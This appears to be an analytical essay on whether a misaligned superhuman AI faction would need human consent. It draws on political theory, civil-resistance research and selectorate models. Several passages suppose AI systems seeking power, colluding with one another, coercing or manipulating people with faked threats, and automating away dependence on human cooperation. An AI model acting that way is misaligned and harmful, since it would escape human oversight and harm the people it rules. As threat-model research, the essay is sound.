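# When a would-be AI ruler would need popular consent and legitimacy

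## The question and the terms it uses

Rulers depend on other people. A king or a conquering general needs soldiers who will fight, officials who will keep the tax rolls, farmers and traders who will pay, and usually some local allies who know the country. Those people can desert, cheat or change sides, so human rulers have generally found willing support worth paying for, whether in wages, offices, protection or respect for local custom. Some researchers think that AI systems may come to compete with people for power, and it is not obvious that an AI ruler would be in the same position. The question is whether a superhuman faction that wanted to rule people would need them to agree. A superhuman faction here means an AI system, or several acting together, that outperforms people at the tasks that matter for gaining power and pursues aims people did not choose. (A general who used obedient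 AI to seize a country would raise some of the same issues, but the aims would be the general's own.)

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that the earliest rulers needed consent. People are nearly equal in bodily strength and, before education, in mental powers, so no single person could have subdued a multitude by natural force. Only the multitude's own agreement could have put anyone in charge. Fleets and armies came later, and Hume noted that their force is itself political, since it exists only because soldiers and sailors already obey someone. He did not think consent explained the governments of his own time, nearly all of which he said began in conquest or usurpation.

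A superhuman faction would break the assumption of near equality. It is less clear whether it would also stop depending on people who obey and so make others obey. Some theorists hold that every ruler depends on such people.

### Compliance, consent and legitimacy

Compliance is doing what a ruler demands, for whatever reason. The political scientist Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) sorts the reasons into fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that a rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. A farmer who hands over a tenth of the harvest may fear the tax collector, may think the king's irrigation works are worth the grain, or may believe that the tenth rightfully belongs to the king. The king gets the same grain in each case, so obedience alone is weak evidence of motive. Fear and self-interest can be hard to tell apart even in principle.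 Hurd distinguishes them by arguing that coercion leaves people worse off than they were before, whereas self-interested people choose the best option available, even if someone else has removed the others.

Consent is compliance given willingly by people who could have refused without unbearable consequences. The ability to refuse is the most important part of this definition. Hume relied on it to argue against the idea that anyone who stays in a country thereby agrees to its government. He pointed out that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real option of leaving. Hume argued that treating the labourer's staying as consent is like saying that a man who wakes aboard a ship at sea accepts the captain's authority because he does not jump overboard.

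"Bearable" is a matter of degree, so some cases are hard to judge. Someone who takes wages from a superhuman faction consents if there are other employers, or savings to fall back on. If the faction owns all the farmland, the same worker may only be complying. Thomas Hobbes, however, held that even a promise to obey a threatening power creates a sovereign just as legitimate as one that people set up by covenant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010).

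The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, also used "voluntary" more loosely. He held that every true relation of command contains some minimum of voluntary submission, but he counted any interest in obeying, whether an ulterior motive or genuine acceptance. By that standard, even a conscript who marches to stay out of prison arguably submits voluntarily, though he does not consent in the sense used here.

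Legitimacy is the belief, among subjects or officials, that a ruler has the right to be obeyed. Weber thought that custom, personal advantage and loyalty, even together, were too unreliable a basis for rule, and that every system of authority therefore tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. This belief can rest on tradition, charisma or law. Under traditional authority, people might obey a chief because their ancestors obeyed the chief's ancestors. Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* calls this the authority of the "eternal yesterday". Under charismatic authority, people are devoted to a ruler they believe has exceptional or even superhuman gifts. The ruler has to keep proving those gifts. A Chinese emperor whose reign brought defeat, drought or floods, for example, had to do public penance and might have to abdicate. Under legal authority, people owe obedience to an impersonal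 order of rules, and to an official only within the limits of the office. Weber did not expect to find any of the three in pure form in a real state.

A new ruler can claim charisma or legality from the start, but needs time to build a tradition of its own. Hume described how subjects obey a usurper at first from fear and necessity, and after enough years come to regard the same family as their lawful princes. They then obey willingly because they believe in the title, though nobody's consent created it. Consent and legitimacy can also each exist without the other. A mercenary may willingly serve a ruler without believing the ruler has any right to command, while a devout subject may believe in the king's right and have no way of refusing him.

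Philosophers often use "legitimacy" to mean a moral right to rule, which a regime might lack however many people believed it had one. They disagree about what confers this right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting, and that even consent cannot legitimize a ruler who overrides natural law. Joseph Raz proposed that an authority is justified if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A wise AI ruler that nobody had chosen could pass Raz's test but fail Locke's. Whether a ruler gets what it needs from its subjects, such as taxes, depends on what they believe, so this report uses "legitimacy" on its own to mean people's belief that a ruler has a right to rule.

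### Misaligned AI and rival factions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI system as misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The mismatch can be trivial, as with a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, an example the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. It can also arise unintentionally. Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Misalignment does not by itself mean that people have lost control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that sufficient safety measures might still hold a misaligned system in check,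 but that researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable one. In the case of a superhuman faction, safety measures did not hold the misaligned AI in check.

The usual argument for expecting such a system to seek power is called instrumental convergence. Staying in operation, money, information and computing power help with almost any goal, so a capable system could be expected to pursue them whatever its final goals are. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes the idea. It calls a goal such as power convergent if a rational agent would more likely than not pursue it, given that we know so little about the agent's final goals that they might as well be random. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent but doubts that it is much use for prediction, because we often can't tell which of an agent's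 options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents most relevant to this report.

Thorstad is more sceptical, arguing that even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of subjugating humanity. Most people would benefit from more money but would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. A system with somewhat wrong goals might have similar scruples. Adam Bales (2024), whose *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* supplies much of the vocabulary for what an AI system might want from people, also guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. It therefore remains an open question whether a superhuman faction will ever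 exist, but what one would need from people does not depend on how likely it is to exist.

There might be more than one such AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states want AI that serves their own interests. Several of them may therefore each build powerful systems, and any of these could turn out misaligned in its own way. The systems' aims would probably overlap in part, since *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that in most real strategic dealings the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. Two misaligned systems might therefore collude against people whenever that served them both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that they could communicate quickly and perhaps inspect one another's inner workings, which might make collusion easier for them than it is for people. The systems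 might also fight each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that one system would move against humans early to get ahead of another, and that people would try to play the two off against each other.

### What a faction could want from people

Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over people, and the argument from instrumental convergence concerns only power to do things. A scientist who gets rich by curing cancer gains this kind of power without taking control of anyone. An AI system would need a further reason to take control of people, and Bales offers two, that their labour is useful and that they might be dangerous.

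The first thing a faction might need from people is their labour, along with the resources they hold. It might have excellent plans but too few workers. It might lack robots that can repair a power line, or need factories that only their present staff know how to run. It would then be in something like a human conqueror's position, and consent could be very useful to it, since people who can refuse to work, or work badly on purpose, have bargaining power. Bales points out that such a system could simply become wealthy and hire people, just as nations often do better by trading with a neighbour than by invading it.

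A faction with no use for human labour might still want people not to shut it down, attack it or build a competitor. It has easier ways to achieve this than winning their consent, because it does not need their enthusiasm, and a frightened or disarmed population may interfere as little as a contented one. Bales suggests that it might be enough to keep a few dangerous technologies out of people's hands, much as governments already do. But how much interference a system can tolerate depends on its goals. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, has reason to treat even slight interference as a threat and repress it, while one that only has to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute has almost no reason to.

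Finally, a faction might want nothing from people, because its machines do every job better and human resistance cannot hurt it. It would then have no use for consent or compliance, and would hardly be a ruler at all. This could be harmless if the faction's goals are modest and it leaves people alone, but it could also take the land, energy and materials that people live on. Bales quotes the extreme version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who remarked that people are made of atoms which an AI could use for something else.

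Ruling people is worthwhile for an AI system only if it is strong enough to control them and still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their anger. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists, since any system able to rule people might already be able to do without them. If capabilities grow gradually, an AI faction might pass through the zone, at first wanting people's labour, later wanting them only not to resist, and finally needing nothing from them. Consent that it once valued highly could then become worthless to it.

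### Coercion, automation and manipulation

Even a faction that wants something from people might get it without their consent. The possible substitutes for consent are coercion, automation and manipulation. Wages are not a substitute, because a faction that pays people who could have refused has bought their consent.

Coercion makes people cooperate out of fear rather than willingness. For example, a faction might tell a city's engineers that it will cut off the water unless they keep the factories running. The engineers comply, but they would stop if the threat went away.

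Automation removes the need for a person to do the work. If robots dig the ore, the supply doesn't depend on whether miners would have agreed to dig it. The same is true of the people who enforce a ruler's orders. Weber observed that a regime can be secure enough to drop even the pretence of a right to rule, because its guards share its interests and its subjects are helpless. Even then, he thought, the basis on which the guards accepted their chief's authority mattered. A faction with machines for guards would not have to care what any human guard believed, though it would have to be sure it could rely on the machines.

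People who are manipulated still act willingly, but for reasons that someone has tampered with. Suppose a faction fakes reports of an approaching enemy army, and a frightened town votes it emergency powers. Under a literal reading of the definition, the town has consented, since its people voted willingly and could have voted no. The faction may also have gained legitimacy in Weber's sense, which depends only on what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the political theorist David Beetham objected to this sense of the word. He argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their merely believing in it is not enough. The townspeople believe that a real enemy justifies emergency powers, but there is no enemy, so on Beetham's account the faction has a following but no legitimacy. It may keep that following only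 as long as the deception holds.

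## The theory that all rule rests on cooperation

Coercion usually takes cooperation too. A king who wants to frighten a village into paying its taxes needs men who are willing to go and do it. A line of political thinkers going back to the sixteenth century concluded from this that no ruler, however brutal, has any power except what other people supply. If that were true of every possible ruler, a superhuman faction would need human cooperation as much as any king did. But these thinkers had human rulers in mind, and some of their arguments apply only to human rulers.

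### From La Boétie to Arendt

In about 1552, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why an "endless multitude" of people puts up with plunder and cruelty from a single man, rather than from an invading army. He answered that a tyrant has only the strength his subjects lend him. They would not need to attack him, because if they stopped supporting him, he would topple like a giant statue that has lost its base. The essay was too radical to publish in La Boétie's lifetime, but copies circulated privately.

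People seldom stop obeying a tyrant, La Boétie thought, partly because of habit. The first generation submits because it has to, and its descendants, having known nothing else, obey without regret. Many people also profit from tyranny. By La Boétie's count, the tyrant listens to five or six favourites, some six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more hold posts under the six hundred. Their service is the most voluntary because they gain from it, and a tyrant who stopped paying them could lose them.

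Almost two centuries later, Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that because the many are stronger than the few, those who govern must rely on what people believe about the benefits of government, the right to power and the right to property. He applied this even to military despotisms. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinions. Hume also argued that fear could not be the foundation of rule, because one man can hurt few people by his own strength. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to obey his order to hurt them, and some of those others must obey for a reason other than fear. This argument would not apply to a tyrant who could hurt people at a distance without anyone's help.

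The German-born philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, built the same idea into her definitions of power and violence. She defined power as the ability of people to act together. It belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. Violence relies on implements such as guns, which multiply one person's strength. At the extremes, power is all against one and violence is one against all. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but Arendt pointed out that this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are prepared to use those weapons. When they are not, the weapons can change hands, as they did within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution.

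Arendt thought that no government had ever rested on violence alone. A totalitarian ruler who governs by torture still needs a secret police and informers. Slave owners, whose slaves outnumbered them, relied on one another's support. During the French unrest of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to win over his generals with concessions. Arendt remarked that he would not have had to leave Paris if he could simply have commanded them.

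Hannah Arendt did not share La Boétie's confidence that refusal brings tyrants down. Guns can produce instant obedience, and they can destroy a group's ability to act together. If Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, she wrote, his campaign would have ended in massacre and submission. But she thought violence could not create power. Occupiers who have won by force usually look for local collaborators at once. Stalin's own officials gave up the terror, she believed, because they saw that it would end by paralysing the whole country.

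Arendt did name one thing that could free a ruler from human support. Robot soldiers might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. (Destroying people is easier than governing them, and she did not claim that robots would let him do the latter.)

All three writers tend to treat the claim that rulers need cooperation as if it showed that they need consent. Arendt called obedience the outward sign of "support and consent", but a conscript who obeys only from fear still carries the rifle. Hume's emperor needed goodwill only from his guards. At most, these arguments show that a human ruler needs compliance from many people and willing support from some of them.

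### Sharp's sources of power

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a practical theory of resistance. His three-volume *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) catalogues 198 methods of nonviolent struggle. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, gives a short version of the theory behind them. His starting point is that a ruler personally has "no more power than any other human being", as he put it in a passage that the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) reproduces. The rest has to come from the society the ruler governs, and Sharp lists six sources of it:

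- authority, meaning how far subjects accept the ruler's right to command (roughly what legitimacy means here)
- human resources, meaning how many people obey or help, and how they are organised
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared faith
- material resources, including money, property, natural resources, transport and communications
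- sanctions, meaning the punishments the ruler can use against subjects or other rulers

For a human ruler, even material resources depend on people. A coal mine is worth little if nobody will dig, and a treasury soon empties if nobody pays in. Sharp concluded that each of the six sources of power depends, directly or indirectly, on subjects' cooperation.

Suppose a president orders the police to clear protesters out of the capital's main square before morning. The order goes to the interior ministry, where officials must write instructions naming units, routes and times. They can delay the order, lose it or ask for a legal opinion. If they pass it on, it travels over telephone and radio networks that technicians keep running. The police chief then needs buses, fuel and drivers, so a strike at the depot could leave his men in their barracks. Officers who do reach the square can make a show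 of effort and arrest nobody, or they can openly refuse to act. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators.

Even if the police obey, the president may not get what he wants. Sharp points out that punishment works only if people fear it and then become willing to cooperate again. The protesters may hold their ground despite the threat of worse. They may also go home and stay away from work, which clears the square but leaves the economy idle. The president can try to punish everyone who refused along the way, but he needs people to carry out those orders too.

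A single refusal is unlikely to stop anything, because a minister can bypass a clerk who withholds an order, and another driver can replace one who calls in sick. Sharp therefore held that refusal must be widespread and continue under repression. It must also be organised, because a ruler can deal with isolated subjects one by one. He called bodies such as churches, villages, occupational groups and political parties "loci of power", and thought that a ruler who had broken them would probably face no effective check. Arendt similarly held that terror works only when people are too isolated to organise.

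Sharp also claimed that rulers need more than "grudging, outward forms of compliance" and that compulsion will never get them enough help. This is much stronger than the claim that rulers depend on other people, because a ruler who depends on miners might still get enough coal by frightening them.

### The record of campaigns since 1900

If rulers depend on cooperation, people who withdraw it should sometimes be able to beat governments that have all the weapons. The best-known test of this is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to bring down a regime, drive out an occupier or win secession. The American civil rights movement is not in the data because it had different kinds of aims.

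The researchers drew their nonviolent cases from the literature on nonviolent conflict and social movements, checked them against other sources, and asked experts which major campaigns were missing. They took most of the violent cases from a database of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this standard, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. When the regime responded with violence, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully.

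Stephan and Chenoweth offered two main explanations. More people are willing to join a campaign that does not ask them to kill, and violence against unarmed people is more likely to backfire on the government, at home and abroad. Both would make it harder for a government to keep the cooperation it needs.

They also looked at defections by security forces, which they defined as large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders, excluding ordinary desertions. Defections more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. They occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. This fits the theory, but a campaign's approaching victory may have caused some of the defections, since soldiers have good reason to abandon a government that is already losing. The researchers counted any defection up to the end of the campaign, so it is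 hard to tell the defections that helped a campaign win from those that happened because it was winning. They had also expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but found no statistically significant effect.

So nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a mass defection of soldiers or police. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians or bureaucrats may have changed sides instead, as in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. In the example of the order to clear the square, the ministry or the workforce may have refused, and the police may never have had to choose whether to obey.

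The data have problems. Many movements use both violent and nonviolent methods, as the African National Congress did in South Africa, but the researchers had to label each campaign as one or the other. They also acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards success, because a nonviolent campaign that the police crush in its first week may be much easier to overlook than a war with a thousand battle deaths. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the main results on effectiveness but discussed how researchers may have missed cases by looking where information was easiest to find.

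This bias matters when judging evidence that seems to contradict Arendt's prediction about Gandhi and Stalin. According to *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, Chenoweth and Stephan's later work found that nonviolent campaigns were as likely to succeed against repressive regimes as against less repressive ones. But the most ruthless regimes are also the most likely to stop a campaign before it grows large enough to enter the data.

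A more basic dispute began in 2026 over the book version of this research, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) tried to replicate the book's findings and concluded that it had misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance. Other results changed when they made modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models. They argued that the data do not establish a large advantage for nonviolent campaigns over violent ones, but stressed that this does not mean nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued a new erratum and corrected tables in April. In August they posted a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page as *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

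So the size of the nonviolent advantage is uncertain, and the figures of 53 and 26 per cent are better read as describing the campaigns in one dataset than as the odds a new movement would face. Crabtree and Holbein question whether unarmed campaigns do better than armed ones, but they do not argue that a government could survive if its soldiers and officials all walked out.

Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth extended the count to 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019. Of those that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones had succeeded, almost the same as before. Since 2010, the rates were below 34 per cent for nonviolent campaigns and 8 per cent for violent ones. In *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022), Chenoweth and Shay also found a decline in nonviolent success, which they dated from 2001. The *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs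 at Harvard's Ash Center, estimates that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed. That figure covers only democracy movements, so it does not show a further fall from 34 per cent.

Chenoweth's preferred explanation in 2020 was that the movements had changed. The average nonviolent campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7 per cent of the country's population at its peak, but since 2010 the average had been only 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth thought better repression mattered less, although governments had learned to infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence. Some people who work with movements now put more weight on what governments have done. In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026), Breza Race Maksimovic argues that regimes have adapted their repression, which has left the theory of nonviolent struggle out of date but not broken. Maksimovic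 and Jamila Raqib, who runs the institute that Sharp founded, both say in a Review of Democracy interview, *Outpaced by Autocrats?* (2026), that movements have fallen behind regimes that studied them closely.

Sharp's theory fits either explanation, which is something of a weakness. He predicted that a regime will fall if enough people refuse for long enough, so when a campaign fails, a defender of the theory can always reply that too few people refused or that they gave up too soon. Success rates are therefore better evidence about how hard it is to organise a mass refusal than about what a complete one would do. Every campaign in the data also faced a human government with human police, so even if every campaign had succeeded, that would not show that all possible rulers depend equally on cooperation.

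### How free people are to refuse

The social scientist Brian Martin objected in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989) that Sharp divides society too simply into rulers and subjects, and treats obedience as each subject's choice. Much of the pressure to obey comes from systems with no ruler at the top, and Martin's examples include capitalism, bureaucracy and patriarchy. A tenant farmer who stops paying rent loses the farm, and a clerk who ignores instructions loses a salary and perhaps a pension, whatever either of them thinks of the president. It is not obvious whose orders they would have to refuse in order to change this.

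Sharp paid some attention to social structure, since his loci of power are institutions, but he was mainly interested in them as places where people can organise against a ruler. The same institutions also teach people to obey and make them depend on one another's obedience. A church can shelter a strike committee or preach that the king rules by God's will. Martin nonetheless thought Sharp's simpler picture was useful to activists, who have to decide what to do next and may get little help from an analysis of capitalism.

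His criticism weakens the claim that servitude is voluntary more than the claim that rulers depend on their subjects. Workers who could get food only from a superhuman faction could hardly refuse to work for it, but if they did, the faction would still lose their labour. Whether a large enough refusal gets started also depends on what each person expects the others to do. None of this matters if the ruler does not need the people who refuse.

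### Galtung's condition

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and one of the founders of peace research, argued that non-cooperation works only where the ruler depends on the people who refuse. Miners can put pressure on a company that wants coal by going on strike. But if the company wants the land under their village instead, a strike does not hurt it, and villagers who leave in protest give it what it wants.

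Sharp had included this condition in his own theory. He wrote that disobedience thwarts a ruler in proportion to the number of people who disobey, the extent of the institutions that join them, and "the degree of the rulers' dependence upon them". If these factors multiply, as the wording suggests, then a ruler who does not depend on those people and institutions at all is not thwarted, however many of them disobey. Sharp did not dwell on that possibility because he held that all rulers depend on their subjects' cooperation. Galtung's condition makes that dependence something to check for each ruler and each group.

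Even human governments vary in how much they depend on the cooperation of the people they rule. South Africa's apartheid economy ran on Black labour, and Chenoweth notes that many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after waves of Black-led strikes and boycotts and under international sanctions. In Bahrain, the monarchy crushed a nonviolent movement in 2011 with forces drawn mostly from outside the group that was protesting. Most of the protesters came from the Shia majority, while the monarchy had recruited its security forces largely from Sunnis, many of them foreigners, and Saudi troops came to help.

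People a ruler does not need may still have some influence through people it does need. Galtung described a chain in which those closer to the ruler take up the cause of those further away. The chain is weaker where the two groups have little in common. Stephan and Chenoweth cite Galtung's *Nonviolence in Israel/Palestine* (1989) when they concede that social, cultural, religious and linguistic differences could reduce a movement's leverage. Conversely, Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* (2026) claims that strong ties between a regime's supporters and its opponents can help set off a cascade of opposition. Arendt described a small case from Berkeley. When the National Guard moved against unarmed students there, some guardsmen openly fraternised with them, and one threw down his weapons and shouted that he could not stand it any more.

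Sharp's premise that a ruler has no more power than any other human being would not hold for a superhuman faction, but the faction could still depend on people. It could be better than any human at planning, engineering and persuasion and still need people to replace a burnt-out transformer. Of Sharp's six sources of power, it would supply much of the skill and knowledge itself, but it might still need people for material resources and sanctions. If it needed only a few thousand electrical engineers, a refusal by everyone else would matter only if it changed what the engineers did.

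Such a ruler would need fewer people to obey the order to clear the square. Software could write and send the instructions, so ministry officials would immediately become unnecessary. Technicians, drivers and police would still be needed until machines could replace them. The protesters' own refusal would also lose much of its force. Sharp argues that a punishment fails unless people become willing to cooperate again, but this assumes that the ruler wants something from them afterwards. A ruler who only wants the square empty does not need the protesters to be afraid or to come to work the next day.

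Galtung's condition does not cover every kind of resistance. Sharp distinguished non-cooperation from nonviolent intervention, such as sit-ins and obstruction, in which people get in the way rather than withhold help. A faction that needed no workers might still face people blocking the road to its power station. But it could remove them by force unless something stopped it, such as a human guard who refused to act, the damage their deaths would do to its own aims, or a rival that would defend them.

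## Whose support counts, and why unwilling majorities obey

Most governments can survive the dislike of many of the people they govern, provided that the people they depend on stay loyal and the rest do not all rebel at once. La Boétie's tyrant listened to half a dozen favourites, and Hume's emperor had to win over only his guards. A ruler who depended on a few thousand engineers and could ignore everyone else would be an extreme case of the same pattern. We therefore need to explain both how much a ruler has to reward the people it cannot do without and why everyone else, who may outnumber them a thousand to one, so rarely acts together.

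### The selectorate and the winning coalition

Selectorate theory uses a mathematical model to address the question about payment. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, S is the electorate and W may be around half of it. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W a small circle of generals and ministers.

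The leader has a budget, which she can spend on public or private goods. Public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, benefit everyone. Private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, go only to the people she chooses. She keeps whatever she does not spend, but she has to match the best offer a challenger could make to her supporters.

Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to every resident. If she needs 10 supporters, she can instead give each of them up to $100 in cash, which they will prefer. If she needs 100, she can give each of them only $10, and they will prefer the public good. The researchers, whose figures these are, put the switch at 50 supporters, when each one's share of the cash is exactly $20. The number of other people who would benefit makes no difference, so even if the public good were worth $20 each to a million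 people, a leader who needed only 10 supporters would still do better to hand out the cash.

The size of the selectorate affects how much she must spend to keep those supporters. A challenger needs some of them to defect, and he can promise them the whole budget in his first year. He can't convincingly promise them much after that, because once in office he will choose the W people he likes best from the entire selectorate. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, so a defector's chance of being among them is W/S.

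A stripped-down version of the model, with no public goods and supporters who care only about money, gives a sense of the amounts. Call the budget R, the yearly payment to each supporter g, and the weight people put on next year's money compared with this year's d. A loyal supporter expects g every year, which is worth g/(1 − d) in total. A defector gets R/W once, and after that has a W/S chance of getting g every year. Setting the two equal gives the least the leader can pay:

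g = (R/W) × (1 − d) / (1 − d × W/S)

With a budget of $1,000, d at 0.9 and 10 supporters from a selectorate of 20, this comes to about $18 each, although the challenger offers $100. If the selectorate is 1,000, it comes to about $10, and the leader can keep roughly $900. Supporters accept this because a defector would give up a steady income for one large payment and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a place on the new payroll.

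Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate. An autocrat should therefore like universal suffrage with rigged elections, since almost anyone could in principle join the coalition and every member is easy to replace. A superhuman faction that could recruit its human helpers from most of the world's population would have the same advantage, as long as one helper was as good as another.

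### How well the theory fits real governments

If the theory is right, governments with larger coalitions should provide more public goods. The researchers who proposed it measured coalition size, W, on a five-point scale using an existing dataset on political regimes. They reported that income, growth, civil liberties, peace and public health all improved as W rose. But their measure was closely correlated with democracy, so other things that democracies do might explain the improvements.

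In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) showed that the statistical technique the group had used to separate the effects of coalition size and democracy was equivalent to leaving democracy out. When they corrected it, 33 of the 70 effects the group had reported lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. For example, larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending, not higher. The group had also estimated that people live about 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this estimate was more than four times too large.

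Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of the technique but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without that technique, and coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a new measure of coalition size that generally accounted for policy better than eight standard measures of regime type, even among non-democracies. *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes* tested the theory on Hong Kong's political change in 1997, with Singapore as a comparison. Public goods increased with coalition size, but spending on private goods changed only when supporters' loyalty changed too.

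Another objection is that the theory considers how many supporters a ruler has but not what they want, which better measurement does not address. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point to China and Vietnam, where narrow elites have presided over rapid growth and large reductions in poverty. They argue that a small coalition will favour development if its members want it or profit from it, and that rulers may also spend money on people outside the coalition for fear of a revolt. The theory has trouble explaining such rulers partly because it groups schools and clinics with free speech and free assembly as the same sort of good, although a government can provide schools and clinics while suppressing those freedoms. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* adds that the selectorate and the winning coalition are questionable concepts where formal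 institutions do not effectively govern a change of leader.

This last problem would be worse with a superhuman faction, because there might be no procedure for replacing it. The budget argument still explains why a ruler with few essential supporters can neglect everyone else, but whether the ruler does so depends on who those supporters are. For example, ten engineers with families in an ordinary town might ask for a hospital there instead of a larger bribe.

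### As the coalition shrinks towards zero

Every human ruler has some winning coalition, even if it is only the secret police that Arendt mentioned. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that AI could replace people in many or all of the functions for which states have needed them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI obedient to a dictator performed the key functions of the state, he would no longer depend on supporters who could abandon him. In selectorate theory's terms, W, the size of the winning coalition, would fall towards zero.

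One might expect the cost of support to fall smoothly along with it, but the stripped-down model gives a different result. Ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000 cost the leader about $100 a year altogether. A single supporter also costs about $100, because a challenger who needs to win over only one person can offer that person the entire $1,000. So if a ruler replaces nine of its ten generals with machines, the tenth can demand nearly as much as all ten did before. The bill disappears only when the ruler replaces the tenth as well. (All this assumes that there is a challenger with money to offer.)

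Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a related conclusion with a model of bargaining between people and AI. An AI that does not care about people will leave them a good share of resources only if it depends on what they supply or if they can do it serious harm. Even when the AI depends heavily on an input, the suppliers do not benefit if several identical groups can provide it, because they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. A small group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere can do well until the AI is nearly independent. In an example Mohseni computed, the rest of the population needed the AI to care about them a great deal, and needed this much earlier.

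The few thousand engineers might therefore become rich if they bargained together, but get very little if the faction could play them off against each other. Their wealth would not necessarily help anyone else. As Mohseni points out, other people's welfare would then depend partly on how the small group chose to treat them.

A ruler with no winning coalition might still want labour or taxes from people who have no power to remove it. In the basic selectorate model, people outside the selectorate can respond to high taxes only by working less. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) adds the option of revolt. In its model, freedoms such as free assembly and a free press make workers more productive, which raises tax revenue, but also make it easier to organise a revolution. A government that relies on taxes therefore loses income if it removes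 those freedoms, while one that relies on oil or foreign aid loses much less.

Their tests fitted this reasoning. When they faced revolutionary pressure, governments with plenty of income from natural resources or aid cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without such income provided more public goods and became more democratic. A faction that got its income from automated factories would be in much the same position as an oil state. It would lose little by banning meetings or closing newspapers, and would have a reason to do so if it thought a revolt could hurt it.

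### Why people obey a ruler most of them oppose

A large hostile population is dangerous only if enough of its members act at about the same time. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how a crowd can fail to do this even if most of its members are willing to join in. Rioting is safer when the riot is large, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before they will join.

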